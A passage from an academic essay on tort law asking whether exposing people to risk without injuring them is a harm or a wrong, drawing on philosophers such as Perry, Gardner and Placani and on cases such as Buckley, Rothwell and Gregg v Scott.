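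But Hurt passes the same test. He could foresee that riding a motorcycle in traffic might get him hurt, and he could have taken the bus. Both men are responsible for the outcome in Perry's sense, so one or both of them must bear the loss that has already occurred. Perry uses fault to decide between them. Fate was careless and Hurt was not, so Fate should pay. Perry describes such arguments as a localised form of distributive justice, since they divide a loss between two people instead of across society.

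This answers a question Perry later raised in *Responsibility for Outcomes, Risk, and the Law of Torts* (2001), which is whether we can justify liability for unintended harm without appealing to its good consequences. He observed that most theorists of corrective justice think we can, but that their grounds are "hardly obvious". His own grounds are more obvious. If somebody must bear the loss, it seems fairer that it fall on the person who was at fault and could have avoided it.

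But the method divides losses, so it doesn't apply to Fortune's case, where nobody has suffered one. (Perry separately denies that a risk is itself a harm.) The method therefore cannot rule out that Fortune owes something on a ground that doesn't depend on a loss.

### Liability as an answer to a victim

In *Tort Law and Moral Luck*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2007) question the assumption that liability ought to match how badly someone behaved. They distinguish causal luck, which affects whether careless conduct injures anyone and how badly, from compliance luck, which affects whether a person manages to meet the law's standard of care. Because that standard is the same for everyone, a clumsy driver may try as hard as a skilled one and still fall below it.

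Waldron and Christopher Schroeder regard causal luck as a reason to think tort law morally arbitrary. Goldberg and Zipursky answer that such luck is unavoidable in a body of law that lets people who have been wronged seek redress. In Waldron's example, Fate and Fortune drive equally carelessly, but only Fate hits someone, Hurt, whose losses come to $5 million. Goldberg and Zipursky think Fate owes Hurt this money as redress, and that Fortune owes nothing because Fortune has no victim. In their view, a judge who made both drivers pay the same would be treating the $5 million as a fine.

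The victim's luck also matters. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann, who doubt that tort law is fair, report in *Accident Law for Egalitarians* (2006) that many egalitarians distinguish burdens that result from informed choices from those that result from luck. By that standard, Hurt has a better complaint than Fate, who at least chose to look at the shoes. Cancelling Fate's debt would only move the bad luck onto Hurt, unless someone else paid.

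This seems to be the best answer to the argument from control. It shows that unequal liability can be fair to two equally careless people, because they may have done different things to other people. But Fortune may still have wronged the motorcyclists near him, if they had a right not to be carelessly endangered. The facts about luck don't settle whether they had that right.

### Duties to try and duties to succeed

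Gardner approaches the problem through the duties themselves. A duty to succeed requires a result, such as not injuring you, and the amount of effort is irrelevant. A duty to try requires effort, and the result is irrelevant. He classifies the duty of care as a duty to try, since nobody can take care to avoid something without trying to avoid it. The tort of negligence involves a mixture, which he calls an obligation "not to fail for want of trying". There are two ways to keep it, and a person breaks it only by failing at both:

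| What happens | Duty to try | Duty to succeed | Duty not to fail for want of trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, nobody injured | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Careful, someone injured | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| Careless, nobody injured (Fortune) | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| Careless, someone injured (Fate) | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The tort of negligence requires both carelessness and injury, which allows two opposite readings. On one, the moral core of the wrong is the failure to take care, and courts require an injury for secondary reasons, such as limiting the number of lawsuits or making damages easier to calculate. They could then relax the injury requirement without changing what the tort is about. On the other reading, which Gardner associates with Honoré, the moral core is injuring someone, and courts require carelessness mainly to be fair to defendants. Dropping the injury requirement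 would then remove the basis of the tort.

Gardner argues that outcomes matter because trying would make no sense if they didn't. To try to avoid hitting a cyclist, you must think there is some reason not to hit him. There can also be reasons to succeed when there is no point in trying. Someone on a remote clifftop who sees a man drowning below has every reason to save him but may have no way to do it, which is why the situation is so horrifying.

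The argument convincingly shows that results give us reasons, but a defender of the harm requirement needs more than that. Gardner concedes that it doesn't quite show that we have *duties* to succeed, because a duty to try could rest on an ordinary reason to succeed. For example, we might have every reason to want no one hurt but owe each other only reasonable care.

Two of Gardner's other claims help the neighbours. He says that one person wrongs another exactly when he breaches an obligation he owes to that person. He also says that the duty of care is a legal obligation owed to the person at risk, and that a careless act breaches it even though the breach alone is not a tort. Together these claims imply that the plant wronged every neighbour on the lucky streets when it skipped the maintenance, even though the law gives them no way to sue. Someone who accepts both claims can still defend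 the harm requirement, but must explain why the law should leave that wrong without a remedy.

### Fried and the driver who must decide now

In *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, Barbara Fried (2012) criticises theories which hold that conduct is impermissible if it seriously harms someone and breaches a duty of care. She argues that they treat risking harm and causing harm as two kinds of conduct when they are the same conduct seen at different times. Fate's only careless act was the glance, which was taking a risk when seen before the traffic slowed and causing an injury when seen afterwards.

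A driver choosing between 50 and 65 miles an hour doesn't know whether he will cause harm, like Fate, or avoid it, like Fortune. Either speed might kill someone but probably won't. The harm half of the test therefore can't help him choose, so only the duty of care can guide him. Fried thinks the theorists she criticises have either not said what that duty requires or described something hard to distinguish from weighing costs against benefits.

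She addresses the rules about what people may do and mostly leaves aside the separate rules about who pays afterwards. So her argument doesn't refute the harm requirement as a rule about payment. The state could forbid the glance because of its risk and still order compensation only when it injures someone.

It does raise a problem for those who defend the requirement by saying that our only duty is not to injure people carelessly. That duty resembles the promise to arrive by noon, but you can be almost certain of keeping the promise if you allow an extra hour. Nobody who drives for a lifetime can be as certain of never hurting anyone, so drivers have to know how much risk is too much. They can't work that out from the duty without a standard for what counts as careless, and that standard has to be about risk.

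Fortune violated any sensible standard of that kind as soon as he turned his head. Whether he owed it to the motorcyclists beside him to keep his eyes on the road is a separate question. A speed limit, for example, binds drivers without giving pedestrians a right to sue.

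## Whether exposure to risk is itself a harm

If exposure to a 1-in-1,000 chance of death is itself a harm, then the chemical plant harmed all 100 neighbours on the day of the leak, whatever happened afterwards. They would satisfy the harm requirement and have no need to attack it, and Coleman could no longer say that they lost nothing.

In *Is Risk a Harm?*, Finkelstein (2003) accepts that "in tort, there can be no damages if no one has been harmed" (quoted by Adar and Perry), and argues that risk is a harm. Some courts already treat a patient's lost chance of recovery as damage, which gives the view some plausibility. But Rowe points out in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* that if the view is true, many more actions would call for compensation than the law now recognises.

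Philosophers call a risk "pure" if it never leads to the injury it threatens and the victim never learns of it. Such cases are the cleanest test of whether exposure to risk is itself a harm. In *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, Bowen (2022) imagines that a woman, Shooter, creeps into the room of her sleeping housemate, Target, plays one round of Russian roulette with the gun pointed at her, and never does it again. The gun doesn't fire. If Target found out the next morning, she might be terrified, buy a lock or move out. Those would be harms, but they would come from finding out. Almost everyone agrees that Shooter did something seriously wrong, but it is harder to say whether Target is any worse off.

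Whether someone exposed to a risk is worse off depends partly on what we compare her condition with. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, discusses a taxi driver who carelessly crashes and breaks his passenger's leg. The passenger misses his flight, which crashes and kills everyone aboard. The passenger is worse off than he was before the taxi crash, but better off than he would have been without it. Perry thinks the comparison with the past is the right test of harm. The choice of comparison makes no difference for the neighbours put at risk by the leak, because their health is what it was before the leak and also what it would have been without it. They can claim to be worse off only if the risk itself counts as a harm.

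### Two kinds of probability

The probability of an injury can mean two things. Epistemic probability is how strongly a rational person should believe something, given certain evidence. Objective probability is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on anyone's evidence. On the most common account in this debate, it is a relative frequency. The objective probability that a fair coin lands tails is one half because, over a very long run of tosses, about half land tails.

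Epistemic and objective probability can differ. If a conjuror hands you a coin with two heads and you have no reason to suspect it, the epistemic probability of tails is one half and the objective probability is zero. Epistemic probability also differs from what a person believes. A drunk driver may feel sure of getting home safely, but the evidence doesn't support that confidence.

### Perry's argument

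Stephen Perry used this distinction to argue against the idea that risk is a harm in "Risk, Harm, and Responsibility" (1995). Handfield and Pisciotta reconstruct his argument, which starts with the question of which kind of probability could harm someone.

Suppose the evidence supports a 25% chance that an action will injure you, but the objective chance, unknown to anyone, is zero. Perry thinks we would say afterwards that there had seemed to be a risk but there was none. It is hard to see how a danger that did not exist could have harmed you. So if risk is a harm, it must be objective risk.

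Objective risk, read as relative frequency, has a different problem. A single pull of a trigger has no frequency. We have to place it in a class of similar pulls and ask how many of those fire, and the answer changes with the class. This is the reference-class problem. Take a round of Russian roulette in which the player spins a six-chamber revolver holding one bullet, points it at someone and pulls the trigger, and nothing happens. The middle figure below is invented, but some such figure would exist:

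| Class of trigger pulls | Share that fire |
|---|---|
| Every pull after a spin, with one bullet in six chambers | 1 in 6 |
| Pulls after a spin that began from this position with about this much force | 1 in 20 |
| Pulls that match this one in every physical detail | 0 |

The last row depends on determinism, the view that the state of the world at one moment, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens next. If determinism is true, trigger pulls that match in every detail all end the same way, so the probability of firing within the narrowest class is always zero or one. Since this gun did not fire, the probability is zero, and on that classification the player put nobody at risk.

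Perry sees no reason to privilege the first row of the table. People generally use the narrowest reference class for which they have decent figures, and he writes that "there is nothing magical about the particular reference class selected". With better measurements of the spin, we would use a lower row. Whether the player harmed someone would then depend on how much we know, which is strange, because a broken leg is a harm whether or not anyone can detect the break.

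The chemical release has the same structure. Suppose researchers discover that the gas kills only people with a gene that one person in 1,000 carries, and that nobody on the lucky streets carried it. Did the plant harm those neighbours until the discovery, and then turn out never to have harmed them?

This argument is strong but has limits. If some events are truly random, the probability may fall between zero and one even in the narrowest reference class. Handfield and Pisciotta don't think the results are absurd enough to make the idea of risk as harm incoherent. Perry did not conclude that negligence law should never make people pay for risk. Adler (2003) went further in *Risk, Death and Harm*, arguing that imposing a risk, in the frequency sense, should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if liability requires harm.

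### Rowe's cases and a reply

Rowe uses his own cases to argue that neither kind of risk is itself a harm. In the first, Beth aims a revolver at Adam, who is enjoying the weather on a park bench, and pulls the trigger. She reasonably believes that one of the six chambers holds a live round, but the round is a blank. The 1-in-6 risk exists only in Beth's mind, and Rowe argues that her belief cannot set back Adam's interests.

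In the second case, Beth builds a machine with 20 lottery balls that will shoot Adam if ball 13 comes out. Here the danger is real, so Rowe asks when it begins to harm Adam. It can't be before Beth starts the machine, and once a ball has come out there is no risk left. That leaves the time when the balls are tumbling. But if a perfect predictor told a guardian who cared only about Adam's interests that ball 13 would stay in, the guardian would pay nothing to stop the machine. If the risk were itself a harm, Rowe says, she should be willing to pay something.

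Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies by changing the account of objective probability. He takes it to be the best judgement an ideal reasoner could make, knowing as much about the relevant facts as it is possible to know. This probability is independent of what anyone actually believes, just as the temperature can make a run unsafe whether or not the runner has checked it. If a perfect prediction about the lottery balls is possible, the objective probability of ball 13 was zero all along, and Rowe's example contains no risk. If no such prediction is possible, the guardian may have good reason to pay.

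The reply is consistent, but it does little to help the neighbours. Whether the plant harmed them would depend on how well anyone could possibly have predicted who would fall ill. If an ideal reasoner could have picked out the carriers of the gene, nobody on a street without carriers was ever at risk. Neither a court nor the neighbours themselves could find out whether the plant had harmed them in this way.

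### What Target might have lost

Even if objective risk exists, someone who calls it a harm has to explain what a person loses by being exposed to it without ever knowing. Finkelstein, as quoted by Rowe, answers that "agents have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks". People prefer not to be in danger, and on her view we harm them when we frustrate that preference.

Exposure to risk can frustrate a person's preferences even if she doesn't know about it. If you want nobody to read your diary, someone who reads it in secret frustrates that want even if you never find out. Critics of this account object that people sometimes want things that are bad for them, so perhaps only the preferences of a fully informed person should count. But a fully informed person would know how everything turns out, so there would be no risks for her to dislike.

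Bowen thinks Finkelstein can escape this objection. Suppose you want a slice of cherry pie and don't know that you have developed an allergy that causes a reaction half the time. We can ask what you would want if you knew about the allergy but not whether it would cause a reaction today. Your preference would then be informed, even though eating the pie would still be risky.

Bowen's own objection is stronger. Dan wants it to snow in the mountains only so that he can go skiing. It snows, but he never goes, so the snow does him no good. Similarly, Target presumably wants not to be in danger because she wants not to be shot. Nobody shot her, so frustrating her desire not to be in danger did not harm her. If some people do hate risk for its own sake, Shooter would harm them and not others, yet what she does seems equally serious whoever is asleep in the bed.

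The legal philosopher John Oberdiek looks to autonomy instead. In *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), he argues that a person needs a range of acceptable options to plan a life, and that imposing a risk takes some of them away. His model is a trap hidden on a path, which removes the safe option of walking there even if you never go that way and never hear about the trap. If someone fires a bullet just past your head, one step to the left would have killed you, so you were briefly less free to move than you thought.

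This account fits traps well but does badly with guns. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, says that the victim of an attempted murder would hardly complain about losing the option of stepping left. She also imagines someone shooting at a person in a coma, who has no options to lose. Bowen makes the same point about babies and about Target, who was asleep and making no choices. A commenter on a review of Oberdiek's article at Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, compares a gun that will kill you only if you stay in your chair with a contraption that will kill you only if you move. The contraption removes far more options, but if you plan to stay put, the gun is the greater worry.

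The Jotwell review itself asks what remains of the lost autonomy once the danger has passed. If someone points a revolver at you through the window while you eat dinner, pulls the trigger without the gun firing, and leaves, you have all the options you had before. This objection is not decisive, because a temporary loss can still be a loss. If someone locks you in your bedroom for an hour while you sleep, you were unable to leave for that hour. But that loss is small, and if Target's complaint were of the same kind, it would be far too slight to explain why playing roulette with her is so bad. The neighbours could truthfully say that it was unsafe to sit in their own gardens for a day, but that is an odd way to describe a 1-in-1,000 chance of death.

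Placani's own account is about dignity, meaning a person's standing as the moral equal of others. She considers people who deliberately raise the chance of an injury because they want it to happen. In her example, a daughter takes aim at her mother from a distance, and a passing car blocks the shot. Placani thinks the mother is already worse off because her daughter has made her a target. Neither the mother nor the person in the coma has to know about the risk to be worse off, so this account handles unaware victims better than Oberdiek's.

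Placani also responds to Perry's 2003 distinction between core interests, such as life and health, and second-order interests that derive from them. Your interest in not being at risk of injury derives from your interest in not being injured, and in Perry's view only a setback to a core interest is a harm. Placani replies that this assumes no core interest is at stake when someone is put at risk. Perry later added dignity to his list of core interests, so if some risks are an affront to dignity, they should count as harms by his test.

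But the risk itself may not explain the harm in Placani's account. Rowe points to the case where Beth's gun holds a blank. Beth treated Adam's life as hers to gamble with, and the affront would be the same whether or not the gun was dangerous. If there is a harm here, it comes from how she treated him. Bowen adds that Placani reverses the order of explanation. Endangering people is disrespectful because we owe it to them not to endanger them, so we would first need to establish that duty, which the appeal to dignity can't do.

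The account also covers only some risks. The plant's managers were not trying to hurt anyone. Placani allows that reckless or careless risks can damage dignity too, but she does not try to say which. The neighbours would have to argue that saving $20,000 by endangering them denied their equal standing. They might well be right, but their claim to have been harmed would depend on first showing that they were wronged.

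### Adding the risk to the injury

Bowen also raises an objection that applies whatever the harm of risk consists in. Suppose someone exposes one victim to a 50% chance of electrocution and another to a 25% chance, and both get the shock. If the shock is a harm of 100 units, and each risk is a further harm equal to its probability times 100, the first victim has suffered 50 + 100 = 150 units and the second 25 + 100 = 125. But both got the same shock, and it seems wrong to say that one was harmed more than the other.

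Finkelstein answers that when the injury happens, it absorbs the harm of the risk, so each victim ends up with a total harm of 100. Placani agrees, and compares the risk to a seed that becomes part of the plant. Bowen replies that the same shock must then have made the first victim worse off by only 50 and the second by 75. He doubts that anyone can give a principled reason for the difference.

There is one, if we treat safety as an asset, an idea that Weinrib considered and rejected for the body. Imagine two houses worth $100,000 each, below two dams that start to leak. Buyers who care only about the average outcome would price them like this:

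| | 50% chance of flood | 25% chance of flood |
|---|---|---|
| Before the leak | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| While the dam leaks | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| If the flood destroys the house | $0 | $0 |
| If workers repair the dam in time | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Here the flood costs one owner $50,000 and the other $75,000, and each ends up $100,000 down, so absorption makes sense. But the bottom row makes sense for the same reason, which is a problem for Finkelstein. When the danger passes, the value comes back, and an owner who didn't sell has lost nothing. Someone who sold while the dam was leaking has a real loss, but the neighbours on the streets that escaped the flood did not sell. So the best explanation of why risk and injury don't add together also suggests that an unrealised risk leaves no harm behind.

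Placani's version avoids this problem, because an insult remains after the danger has passed. But for the same reason, she can't treat the insult as part of any injury that follows. She would do better to accept that someone shot on purpose suffers both the wound and the contempt.

### A wrong without a harm

The plant may still have wronged the neighbours even if exposing them to risk did not harm them. The claim that the plant harmed them is easily confused with the claim that it wronged them, and some opponents of liability for risk reject both.

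Heidi Hurd, Moore's co-author, argued in a 1996 article, which Placani quotes, that risking cannot itself be the wrong because "to risk is to risk a wrong". If endangering people were the wrong, endangering them would mean risking endangering them, and we would never reach what they were in danger of. Placani answers that the risking and the injury it may lead to are two different kinds of wrong. A simpler answer is that the thing risked is an injury, such as a broken leg. We can describe a broken leg without calling it a wrong, and then ask without circularity whether it is wrong to risk one.

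Hurd also argues, as she did with Moore, that risks are only estimates and so not something one person does to another. Scheuerman, in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, similarly calls risk "merely an estimate" of whether something bad may happen. Her main example is the lawsuits that Toyota owners brought around 2010 over sudden acceleration. Many of these owners had never had the problem and did not claim any distress about it.

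This argument is close to Perry's and about as good against the view that risk is a harm. It is much weaker against the view that risk is a wrong, because any wrong to Target would be Shooter's act of pulling the trigger when the evidence gave a 1-in-6 chance that it would kill her, not the probability itself.

Handfield and Pisciotta argue that wrongness, unlike harm, properly depends on the evidence available to the person acting. A company that sells a pill that damages people's kidneys is not careless if nobody could have known about the damage, but it is careless if it keeps selling the pill after good studies have revealed it. The pill does the same damage in both cases, and only the wrongness changes. The standard is the evidence that a reasonable person would have used, so the company can't excuse itself by ignoring the studies. Similarly, if physicists later proved that Shooter's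 gun was bound not to fire when she pulled the trigger, we would still criticize her, because she did not know that.

This removes the reference-class problem from the argument, because we now need only the probability that it was reasonable to act on, not the one true probability that the gun would fire. The reasonable probability is enough for David McCarthy's account of liability for risk, which Handfield and Pisciotta are defending, because on that account imposing a risk violates a right.

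Even if an act was wrong on the evidence, it may not have wronged a particular person. Hurd and Moore could agree that Shooter is as blameworthy as a murderer and still say that she violated none of Target's rights. The evidence-based view implies, perhaps oddly, that the plant also wronged neighbours whose genes made them immune to the gas, because the managers knew nothing about anybody's genes and treated everyone on the street alike.

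Bowen sketches a way to fill the gap without relying on evidence. A ball at the bottom of a hole and a ball balanced on the tip of a cone may both be still, but a breath of wind would knock the second one off. He suggests that we have rights to be safe like the first ball. Target has a right that Shooter not play roulette only if the game leaves her seriously worse off in at least one closely similar situation. It does, because the cylinder could easily have stopped one chamber further on. This captures what people mean when they say "you could have killed me". But someone has to decide which situations are close enough, including whether a world in which an immune neighbour carries the dangerous gene is a close one. This seems to be another form of Perry's question about which class to use.

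Perry never accepted that risk is a harm, yet Bowen lists his "Torts, Rights, and Risk" (2014) among the works that support a right against being put at risk. These positions are consistent because an interest that derives from another can still support a right. People want their front doors locked only because of what might happen if they weren't, but a landlord who secretly removes the lock wrongs the tenant even if no burglar comes. If the neighbours have a right like the tenant's, the plant violated it when the valve failed. They would still have no injury to show a court, so they would need a remedy that does not require one.

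## Claims for medical monitoring, fear and lost chances

Some people who have inhaled a dangerous substance but are still healthy win damages in court. They claim for a loss the exposure has already caused, such as the cost of medical tests or the distress of fearing disease. Patients whose doctors missed a diagnosis have similarly claimed for a lost chance of recovery. A judge who accepts one of these losses can rule for the plaintiff and keep the harm requirement without deciding whether risk is itself a harm.

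### The cost of medical tests

Michael Buckley was a pipefitter for the Metro-North railroad. For three years he worked around pipe insulation for about an hour a day, and he was often covered in dust that contained asbestos. One expert testified that this exposure had added 1% to 5% to his risk of dying of cancer or another asbestos disease, and another said 1% to 3%. Even 1% is ten times the risk to each neighbour of the chemical plant. Regular check-ups found nothing wrong. He sued under a federal statute that lets railroad workers recover for an "injury" resulting from their employer's negligence, seeking the cost of future check-ups and damages for his fear of cancer. The railroad admitted that it had been careless.

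In *Metro-North Commuter R.R. v. Buckley* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Buckley's claims for his fear and for the cost of medical check-ups. An injured plaintiff can normally recover the medical expenses of the injury, but the Court held that Buckley's fear was not an injury he could recover for, so he could not claim the check-ups as an expense of it. His remaining argument was that the cost of the check-ups was itself an injury. The Court noted that courts allowing such claims had suggested or imposed special limits, and it refused to create an unlimited right to a lump sum regardless of what insurance would pay.

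Buckley wanted $950 a year for 36 years, or $34,200. Geistfeld (2024) recounts in *The Equity of Tort Claims for Medical Monitoring* that the justices compared this with the average settlement of about $12,500 that a group of asbestos manufacturers had paid to people with actual injuries.

The $34,200 depended on the price of the tests and would have been the same whether the added risk was 1% or 5%, so it would not have been a payment for the risk. If a death is valued at $5 million, the expected loss is $50,000 at a 1% risk and $250,000 at a 5% risk.

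The highest court of Massachusetts let a similar claim go ahead in *Donovan v Philip Morris* (2009). The plaintiffs were smokers aged 50 or over who had each smoked at least 20 pack-years of Marlboros and did not have lung cancer. They wanted the company to pay for a programme of chest scans, as Patricia Lowe had in Oregon, where she lost her case a year earlier. The Massachusetts judges thought tort law had developed around crashes and blows and had to adapt to poisons that work slowly. They required a plaintiff to show bodily changes, even if only subcellular, that substantially increased the risk of a serious disease, and a test that could catch the disease early enough to help. They did not decide whether someone who needs tests but has no such changes could claim.

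The bodily change keeps Donovan formally within the harm requirement but does little to explain the award. A few altered cells cause a smoker no loss by themselves, but the scan costs money, and she would need it just as much if her risk showed up only in statistics. The plant's neighbours would fail the Massachusetts test because the gas caused no bodily change in them.

### The American Law Institute's rule

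The American Law Institute has gone further than Massachusetts and dropped the bodily change. Schwartz and Appel (2024), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts Proposes Abandoning Tort Law's Present Injury Requirement*, print the version that its members debated in 2023. It would make a defendant pay for monitoring, even if the plaintiff shows no present bodily harm, on these conditions:

- The defendant's tortious conduct exposed the plaintiff to a significantly increased risk of serious future bodily harm, and so created the need for monitoring.
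- Tests exist that can detect the harm early enough for treatment to help.
- Doctors would not normally recommend the same tests to someone without the exposure.
- The tests are reasonably necessary by accepted medical standards.

The drafters set no minimum figure for the risk. They thought that if a chemical raised someone's chance of cancer from 0.8% to 2%, the increase was well above the threshold, but that even a tripled risk could be insignificant if it stayed tiny. A 1-in-1,000 chance of death might be above or below the threshold.

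Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, defends monitoring claims against the concern that liability would grow without limit if the law didn't require harm. He argues that sensible testing reduces a defendant's total bill, because it prevents some of the illnesses the defendant would otherwise pay for. Suppose a $1,000 test for each of the plant's 100 neighbours would prevent half of the expected deaths. The plant would spend $100,000 on tests, and its expected bill for deaths would fall from $500,000 to $250,000, so it would save $150,000 on average. If no neighbour would have died even without testing, the plant would pay $100,000 instead of nothing, but Geistfeld thinks this is irrelevant if the only concern is the size and predictability of liability. The saving would disappear, though, if the illness took so long to appear that few families could prove what had caused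 it.

Another possible answer is that the requirement saves money for people with physical injuries. Trusts set up by bankrupt asbestos companies often pay victims only a fraction of what they are owed, and claims from people who have suffered only worry or financial loss would leave even less for them. Geistfeld accepts that the worst injuries should have priority, but he argues that people who will get cancer later deserve the same concern as people who have it now, and that damages after the diagnosis are a poor substitute for catching it early. He would cap each monitoring award at what an injured victim can expect to recover, and subtract anything health insurance pays. On the figures in Buckley's case, such a cap might cut the claim from $34,200 to about $12,500.

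He also considers the view that the requirement keeps tort law from interfering with contracts, since buyers and sellers can usually decide between themselves who bears a financial loss. He says this reasoning doesn't apply to the cost of tests, because nobody bargains over monitoring for a defect they don't know about.

Victor Schwartz and Christopher Appel, who practise at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a firm known for defending companies, think courts should reject the rule. They cite a survey by opponents within the institute that found 28 jurisdictions against such claims and 14 in favour in some form, though none of the 14 had exactly this rule. The drafters thought the courts that had directly considered the question were split about evenly. Schwartz and Appel also worry about how many people could claim. About 73 million Americans live within three miles of a Superfund site, a contaminated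 site under the federal clean-up programme. After West Virginia's highest court accepted monitoring claims in 1999, thousands of people pursued them, and one group of about 8,500 won $130 million, or roughly $15,000 each. Schwartz and Appel add that healthy people who receive a lump sum have little reason to spend it on tests for an illness they will probably never get.

The last problem is easy to solve. A court can order that the tests be paid for out of a supervised fund, as the 2023 draft provides. It is harder to make sure that money remains for the sick. The drafters suggested that a court might refuse monitoring if it would seriously endanger later victims' compensation, but they made this optional and didn't explain how a defendant would prove the danger. Geistfeld's cap limits the size of each award but not the number of awards.

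The American Law Institute's members ran out of time to vote on the section in 2023 and approved a revised draft in 2024, according to the project page for the institute's *Torts*. They approved the whole volume in May 2025, and the approved drafts are the institute's official position until the final text appears (American Law Institute, *Torts*, 2025). A Restatement binds nobody unless a court adopts it. New Hampshire's highest court had already refused to treat the present cost of testing as an injury (Inside Class Actions, *New Hampshire Supreme Court Rejects Medical Monitoring Claims*, 2023). In October 2025 the Colorado Court of Appeals also rejected claims for monitoring without injury, though federal judges had predicted that Colorado would probably allow them (Dechert, 2025). The plaintiffs in that case alleged that their bodies had absorbed and metabolised ethylene oxide, a toxic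 gas, near a sterilisation plant, but this allegation did not establish a present injury (McGuireWoods, 2025).

A case much like the chemical release reached Georgia's highest court in 2026. A fire at a chemical plant in September 2024 sent up a toxic plume, and the authorities ordered more than 17,000 people to leave. Residents and businesses asked for a monitoring programme without relying on any present physical injury. In *Bio-Lab, Inc. et al. v. Fannie Tartt et al* (Bethel, 2026), the judges declined to decide whether they could have one. They said a plaintiff needs a legally recognised injury, which can exist without actual damage, and left a federal trial court to decide whether these plaintiffs had alleged one. The opinion, issued that August, still cited the institute's 2024 draft.

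A neighbour who never hears about the leak will not pay for any tests. The institute's rule might help a neighbour who hears about the leak while she could still fall ill, if a useful test exists. On the lucky street, the danger passed long ago, so there is nothing left to test for.

### Fear of a future disease

The federal statute that Buckley relied on lets a worker recover for emotional distress if the employer's negligence caused a "physical impact" or put him in immediate danger of physical harm. Buckley argued that three years of exposure to asbestos dust was a physical impact, and a lower court agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because in the earlier cases the impact had caused, or might have caused, immediate injury. It held that contact with a substance that may cause disease many years later was not a physical impact, so Buckley could not recover for his fear unless he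 developed symptoms.

Many states have a similar rule about immediate danger, so the pedestrian who jumps out of the way of a car may be able to recover for serious distress. The award compensates her for the fright, so she gets nothing if she is looking at her phone and never sees the car, even if it comes just as close.

Some courts read Buckley's case broadly. The U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Norfolk v. Ayers* mentions a Georgia court that refused damages for fear of cancer to a plaintiff who already had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. In *Norfolk & Western Railway v. Ayers* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that railroad workers with asbestosis could recover for a genuine and serious fear of cancer as part of their pain and suffering. The trial judge had told the jury not to award damages for the increased risk of cancer itself. Justice Kennedy objected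 in dissent that asbestosis does not turn into cancer, so the fear came from the exposure, not the disease.

He had a point, because a worker with mild asbestosis and a worker with clear lungs may be equally afraid of cancer, for the same reason, and only the first can recover damages for that fear. Asbestosis shows that the exposure was heavy, and requiring it limits the number of plaintiffs, but the disease does not cause the fear of cancer in the way a broken leg causes pain.

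English judges faced a harder version of this problem in *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co* (2007). Careless employers had exposed the claimants to asbestos at work, and X-rays showed pleural plaques, patches of thickened tissue on the lining of the lungs. Plaques almost never cause symptoms and do not turn into anything worse, but they show that asbestos has entered the body. English courts had awarded modest sums for them since the 1980s, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, ended this practice. It held that plaques which left a man no worse off were not damage, and that neither was the risk of a future disease or anxiety about it. The claimants argued that the three together were enough, but the judges saw no reason why they should be when none of them counted as damage alone.

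One claimant, Mr Grieves, became clinically depressed after learning about his plaques. English law treats a recognised psychiatric illness as an injury, so he could show damage. He lost because his employer could not have foreseen that a reasonably robust person would fall ill at the news. The Scottish Parliament later passed a statute that lets people in Scotland sue for plaques.

Claims for fear give a careless company a reason to keep quiet, because people who don't know about a danger can't fear it. An unaware neighbour of the plant would recover nothing, even in a court that compensated all well-founded anxiety.

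### Lost chances of recovery

In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor carelessly told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and the mistake delayed his treatment by nine months. The trial judge found that the delay had reduced his chance of a cure, defined as ten years without the disease, from 42% to 25%.

Of 100 patients like him, 42 would be cured with prompt treatment, but only 25 are cured after the delay. Of the 75 who are not cured, 17 would have been cured with prompt treatment and 58 would not. For any one of those 75, the chance that the delay made the difference is 17 in 75, or about 23%. He therefore can't prove that, more likely than not, the doctor deprived him of a cure.

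Gregg therefore argued that the fall from 42% to 25% was itself a loss. The House of Lords rejected this by three to two. Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought it irrational to compensate a patient who loses a 55% chance of recovery but not one who loses a 45% chance. Lord Hoffmann answered that the law treats events as having definite causes. On that view, Gregg's outcome already depended on facts about his body that nobody knew, and the percentages only measured the doctors' ignorance. Stephen Perry makes much the same argument against treating risk as a harm. Baroness Hale worried that if the law compensated lost chances, a patient who could prove a 60% probability that a doctor had injured her might receive only 60% of her damages instead of all of them.

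Gregg was still alive when he lost his case, about ten years after the misdiagnosis. That makes his claim closer to that of the plant's neighbours than most lost-chance claims, which families usually bring after a death. But he had cancer, and it had spread during the delay. Lord Hope, the other dissenter, relied on the tumour's growth as a physical injury. The neighbours stayed healthy, though their chance of doing so had dropped from 100% to 99.9%. Of the three kinds of claim, a claim for a lost chance comes closest to compensating for the risk itself, because the payment would depend on how much the probability changed. Even so, a court could have decided for Gregg and still rejected the neighbours' claim.

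### Barker v Corus and the missing cause

A year later, Lord Hoffmann did describe a risk as damage. *Barker v Corus* (2006) concerned a man who had died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. He had worked with asbestos for two employers and also while self-employed, and scientists could not tell which exposure had caused the disease. In 2002 the House of Lords had made an exception for such cases, letting victims sue any employer that had carelessly added to the risk. In *Barker*, the majority held that each employer owed only a share of the compensation, in proportion to the risk it had created. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the damage each had caused was the risk.

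This does not give the neighbours what they need, because Barker had already died of the disease and his family could not prove whose asbestos had killed him. Like the California case of the two hunters and the DES cases, his case is about an unproved cause. The neighbours' case is about an unrealised risk, since on a lucky street the source of the gas is certain and no one has died.

Lord Hoffmann recognised that if the risk were the damage, Barker's healthy workmates would have suffered it too. He answered that the exception applies only once someone has the disease, and in Rothwell the following year he joined the other judges in holding that a risk of future disease is not damage. These positions are compatible, but only because the risk in Barker's case is used just to divide liability for an illness that has already happened. In a 2012 insurance case, most of the judges of the UK Supreme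 Court preferred to say that the employers were liable for the mesothelioma itself.

Proportional shares also left families without full compensation when an employer had gone out of business. Within three months, Parliament passed a statute making each responsible employer liable to a mesothelioma victim for the whole loss.

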